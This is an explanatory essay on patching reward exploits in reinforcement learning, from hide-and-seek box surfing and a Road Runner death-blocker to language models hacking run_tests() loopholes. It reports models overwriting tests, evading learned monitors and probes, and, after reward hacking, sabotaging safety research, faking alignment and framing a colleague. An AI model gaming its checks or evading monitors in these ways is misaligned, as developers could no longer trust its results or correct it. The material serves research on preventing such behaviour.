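| Leave it and watch | Count the ramps that end up outside | The exploit may replace the behavior the designers want |

Fixing the code is usually the best choice because it removes the cause, and agents don't have to learn to avoid anything. But the fix has to address the specific cause. If agents could push themselves only while touching the floor, box surfing would stop, but an agent on top of a box would be stuck there. A better fix would apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. A seeker holding the box beneath it would then stay in place, while agents could still walk across boxes.

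Forbidding a bad state is useful when the state is easy to describe but its cause is hard to find. A fix of this kind led to the wall moonwalk in Super Mario Bros., so such a fix needs as much testing as the original bug.

Ending the episode early can help agents learn. Dharna and colleagues explain that without a height limit to end the episode, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, then fall over and thrash on the floor, and the penalties for wasted energy would make its earlier steps look bad too. But ending early also changes the total reward. A walking robot that earns 1 point per step loses all its future points when it falls, so it learns to stay up. A hider that loses 1 point per step while seekers can see it could avoid losing up to 100 points by ending the episode with 100 steps left. Treating the end as a truncation, like a time limit, removes most of this incentive.

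Leaving an exploit in place makes sense when the goal is to find out what agents can discover, as it was for OpenAI, but much less sense when developers will use the trained policy for something else.

### A learned block in Road Runner

Some bad states are hard to describe in code. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed. Agents learned to repeat part of level 1 by dying at the right moment, because they scored more there than they could on the harder level 2. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tried to prevent all deaths on level 1. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked any move that was about to kill it. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. When the Blocker classified a move as deadly, it substituted a safer one and the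 agent received a penalty.

Deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote there. The Blocker failed to stop this, presumably because the scene looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without a Blocker. The agent could find this failure without knowing anything about the Blocker, just as a language model can exploit a verifier without seeing its code.

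The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The death rate fell 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That still allows about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames, which gives the agent many chances to find another gap during training. Changing the reward code might have worked better. If the agent could score only once for each part of level 1, repeating a part would earn it nothing, however it died.

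A Blocker worked perfectly in Pong, even on an agent previously rewarded for making forbidden moves. But the forbidden area was just the bottom of the screen, which a line of code could have checked for.

Examples for training a detector should be collected before the agent learns to avoid the exploit. In Pong, about one frame in 166 showed a forbidden move at first, so a person could label 120 examples in about four hours. After the agent learned to avoid these moves, they appeared in only about one frame in 100,000, and Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

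### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

Saunders and colleagues also tested penalties without a Blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, but the agents never completely stopped the behavior it was meant to prevent. In Pong, this seems to be because the agent forgot the penalty. An agent that avoids a move no longer sees the penalty for it, and its network gradually changes as it learns other things. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent stopped making forbidden moves entirely only when the researchers ended its learning and made it always choose its most probable action. A fix in the environment's code works whether or not the agent remembers it.

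Developers training language models have two other options when they can't fix a loophole. With screening, they remove responses that a detector flags, so the model doesn't learn from them. With inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it may use the exploit, then remove that permission after training. They hope the model will associate the exploit with the permission and not use it otherwise.

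A comparison of all three used the small language model Qwen3-4B and the same kind of `run_tests()` loophole as *SimHack*. The model hacked in 0.09 percent of responses before training. The table shows its behavior after 200 training steps, with three runs of each setup. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No protection | 79 percent of responses hacked |
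| Penalty, perfect detector | About 0 percent |
| Screening, perfect detector | 0.9 percent |
| Penalty, simulated detector with 90 percent accuracy | 15 percent on average, with one run learning to hack |
| Penalty, probe | 0 percent |
| Screening, probe | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Screening, language model as judge | Two of three runs learned to hack |
| Inoculation prompting | Ranged from little hacking to nearly complete hacking |

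Screening was less reliable than penalties because it doesn't discourage related behavior. Even with a perfect detector, the model increasingly wrote responses that solved the problem but also tried to overwrite the tests. However, at equal detector accuracy, screening reduced the model's programming ability by about 2 percentage points less than penalties did. The inoculation prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced programming ability the most.

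The size of the penalty matters too. As in *SimHack*, passing the tests raised a response's reward from 0.5 to 3.5. A flagged response kept only the 0.5. If the detector catches 90 percent of exploits, an exploit earns on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest failure gets a reward of 0.5, so on a problem the model can't solve, the exploit still gets a higher reward than failing honestly. Reducing the reward for a flagged response to −0.5 would lower the exploit's average reward to −0.1, but it would also penalize honest responses more when the detector flags them by mistake.

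*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested penalties with ten runs per setup and twice as many training steps. Most runs that used a probe or a judge model still learned to hack, because the model being trained found kinds of responses that the detectors missed. That probe's training data came from other tasks. A probe trained on examples of the same exploit did suppress it, which may explain the better result in the smaller comparison.

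A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated detectors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. Wong and colleagues also found less hacking when they included easier problems. When the model could solve about 35 percent of problems, the average reward was about 1.25 for an honest attempt and 0.8 for an exploit when the detector was 90 percent accurate.

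*Countdown-Code* reports more favorable results for inoculation prompting. Telling the model during training to exploit the loophole nearly eliminated hacking once the instruction was removed. But the model solved fewer tasks honestly in early training and only partly caught up later, whereas penalties preserved its honest performance.

### Testing the patch

A test of a patch should check that the exploit no longer works and that everything else still does:

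1. Replay the recorded exploit and variants of it. For the ramp, this means trying many angles and speeds in every corner. For a verifier, it means rewording the response. When Ray reworded wrong responses without changing the trick behind them, the share that worked as exploits hardly changed. It went from 50 to 51 percent for math, from 87 to 89 percent for tool calls, and from 56 to 53 percent for programs. A patch that blocks only the recorded wording is therefore nearly useless.
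2. Replay legitimate solutions and compare their rewards with the old ones. Hiders should still be able to carry a ramp to the edge and lock it, for example. Ray tested two program checkers on 4 correct and 16 incorrect programs. The buggy one accepted all 20, and the strict one accepted only the 4 correct ones. Four correct programs are too few to rely on, though, since a checker that wrongly rejects half of all correct programs would accept all four about 6 percent of the time.
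3. Search again near the patch, starting from the states or responses that led to the old exploit. If the original bug took about 1,000 tries to find, 3,000 tries would have a 95 percent chance of finding another that is equally easy to reach.
4. Save all of this as a regression test and run it after every later change. In some versions of hide-and-seek without walls and with one agent per team, hiders again ran away behind boxes. A developer who removed the walls for some unrelated reason would want a test to catch this.

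Adding checks to a verifier one at a time makes it easier to see which check has started rejecting correct answers. Similarly, if several exploits in a simulator are patched at once, a change in legitimate rewards could come from any of the patches.

These tests can't show what agents will do in the patched environment over a long training run. Baker and colleagues designed another game in which hiders had to protect food from seekers, and expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. To keep the hiders near the food, the researchers penalized them for going too close to the walls after the preparation phase. The hiders instead used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them behind boxes. Replaying known strategies would not have revealed this, but a short training run might at least have shown hiders starting to push seekers.

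### Why it matters when the patch comes

Developers have a strong reason to patch an environment before training, because a model that learns to cheat in one place may behave worse elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned reward hacking in its real coding environments. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to be aligned with what their developers wanted. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behavior to general misconduct "emergent misalignment." *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the hacking, varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting.

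Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat. They tested the model in unrelated situations, such as one where it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained in a patched version of the environment also scored lower on misalignment, and models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never hacked.

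Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end nearly every response was a hack. In one set of runs, misalignment stopped rising once hacking had become dominant, so a patch at that point would have come too late to prevent the misalignment.

In that set of runs, Jose and Stastny tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favorably of hacking, but after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Asking a model whether an exploit is harmless is evidently not a reliable way to predict how learning the exploit will affect it.

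Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have been less consistent. The UK's AI Security Institute trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They reliably learned to hack, but only some became misaligned. In the most extreme case, a small Olmo model framed its colleague in 65 percent of tests. The institute also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The wider effects of reward hacking seem to depend on the model and how developers train it. Nobody can yet predict these effects well enough to know which exploits are safe to leave unpatched.

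### Restarting or continuing

If the agent has already found the exploit during training, developers have to decide whether to continue training the current policy or start again. None of these experiments patched an environment partway through training and compared the two choices, so the evidence is indirect.

Some evidence favors restarting training. *Countdown-Code* removed examples of cheating from the data used to train the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking then stayed near zero for the whole run, even though the loophole was still there, and the model's true success rate reached about 78 percent. This suggests that a policy that starts without the habit of hacking is much less likely to learn it. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on responses from three runs that had learned to hack, then repeated those runs from the beginning with the probe as a penalty. None of them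 learned to hack again, so responses from a failed run can help prevent hacking when training restarts.

Continuing to train a policy that has learned an exploit can also be slow. Suppose 99 percent of its responses use an exploit that no longer works, and half of the remaining 1 percent solve the problem. A group of 16 responses would then contain a correct one only about 8 percent of the time. In every other group, all the responses would get the same reward, so GRPO would have no training signal. The rare correct responses would get high scores, so the model would probably return to honest solutions eventually. But that wouldn't show that the wider effects of learning the exploit were gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts.

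The main argument for continuing training instead of restarting is that it saves time and compute. With the default settings, the hide-and-seek agents took 34 hours and 132 million episodes to learn to defend against ramps. At that speed, repeating the 380 million episodes that came before box surfing would take about four days. Restarting a large language model's training could waste much more time and compute.

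Going back to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared is often a good compromise. Developers can run several saved checkpoints on the patched tasks with the unpatched verifier to find when the exploit first became more common than it was before training. They should go back a little further, because related behavior can grow before an exploit succeeds. A restart makes more sense if the exploit was already common in the first checkpoints, or if it involved something as serious as tampering with tests. Continuing training is usually fine for a simulated robot that nobody will use outside the simulator.

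### Is patching endless?

Some researchers doubt that patching can keep up with new exploits. Hide-and-seek agents found new exploits after the walls were added, and OpenAI wrote that agents quite often exploit an environment in ways its designers didn't intend. Dharna and colleagues advise developers not to trust a new objective even after extensive testing. If every environment has more exploits than anyone can find, it may be better to make training robust to them.

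Inoculation prompting is one way to do this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another, which labels training prompts with descriptions of how the responses will be evaluated. This is meant to teach the model how weak feedback relates to the behavior its developers want, so that it behaves well under a stricter evaluation. So far, only two small proof-of-concept experiments have tested the method.

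These methods do more to prevent the wider harm of an exploit than to prevent wasted training. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models did not become broadly misaligned, but they still learned to cheat on the programming problems. A developer who wants a model that programs better still has to fix the tests. Inoculation also works better when the developer knows which behavior to allow. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work showing that complex traits need specific prompts, and a developer can't write a specific prompt for an exploit that nobody has found.

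Patching is worthwhile even if some exploits remain. Once the bugs that are easiest to find in training are fixed, the model gets more practice at the real task before it finds another. Developers should therefore patch the exploits they know about and use inoculation prompts for any they may have missed. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompts can speed up hacking, which is a drawback in a real training run but would be useful in a trial run meant to find exploits.
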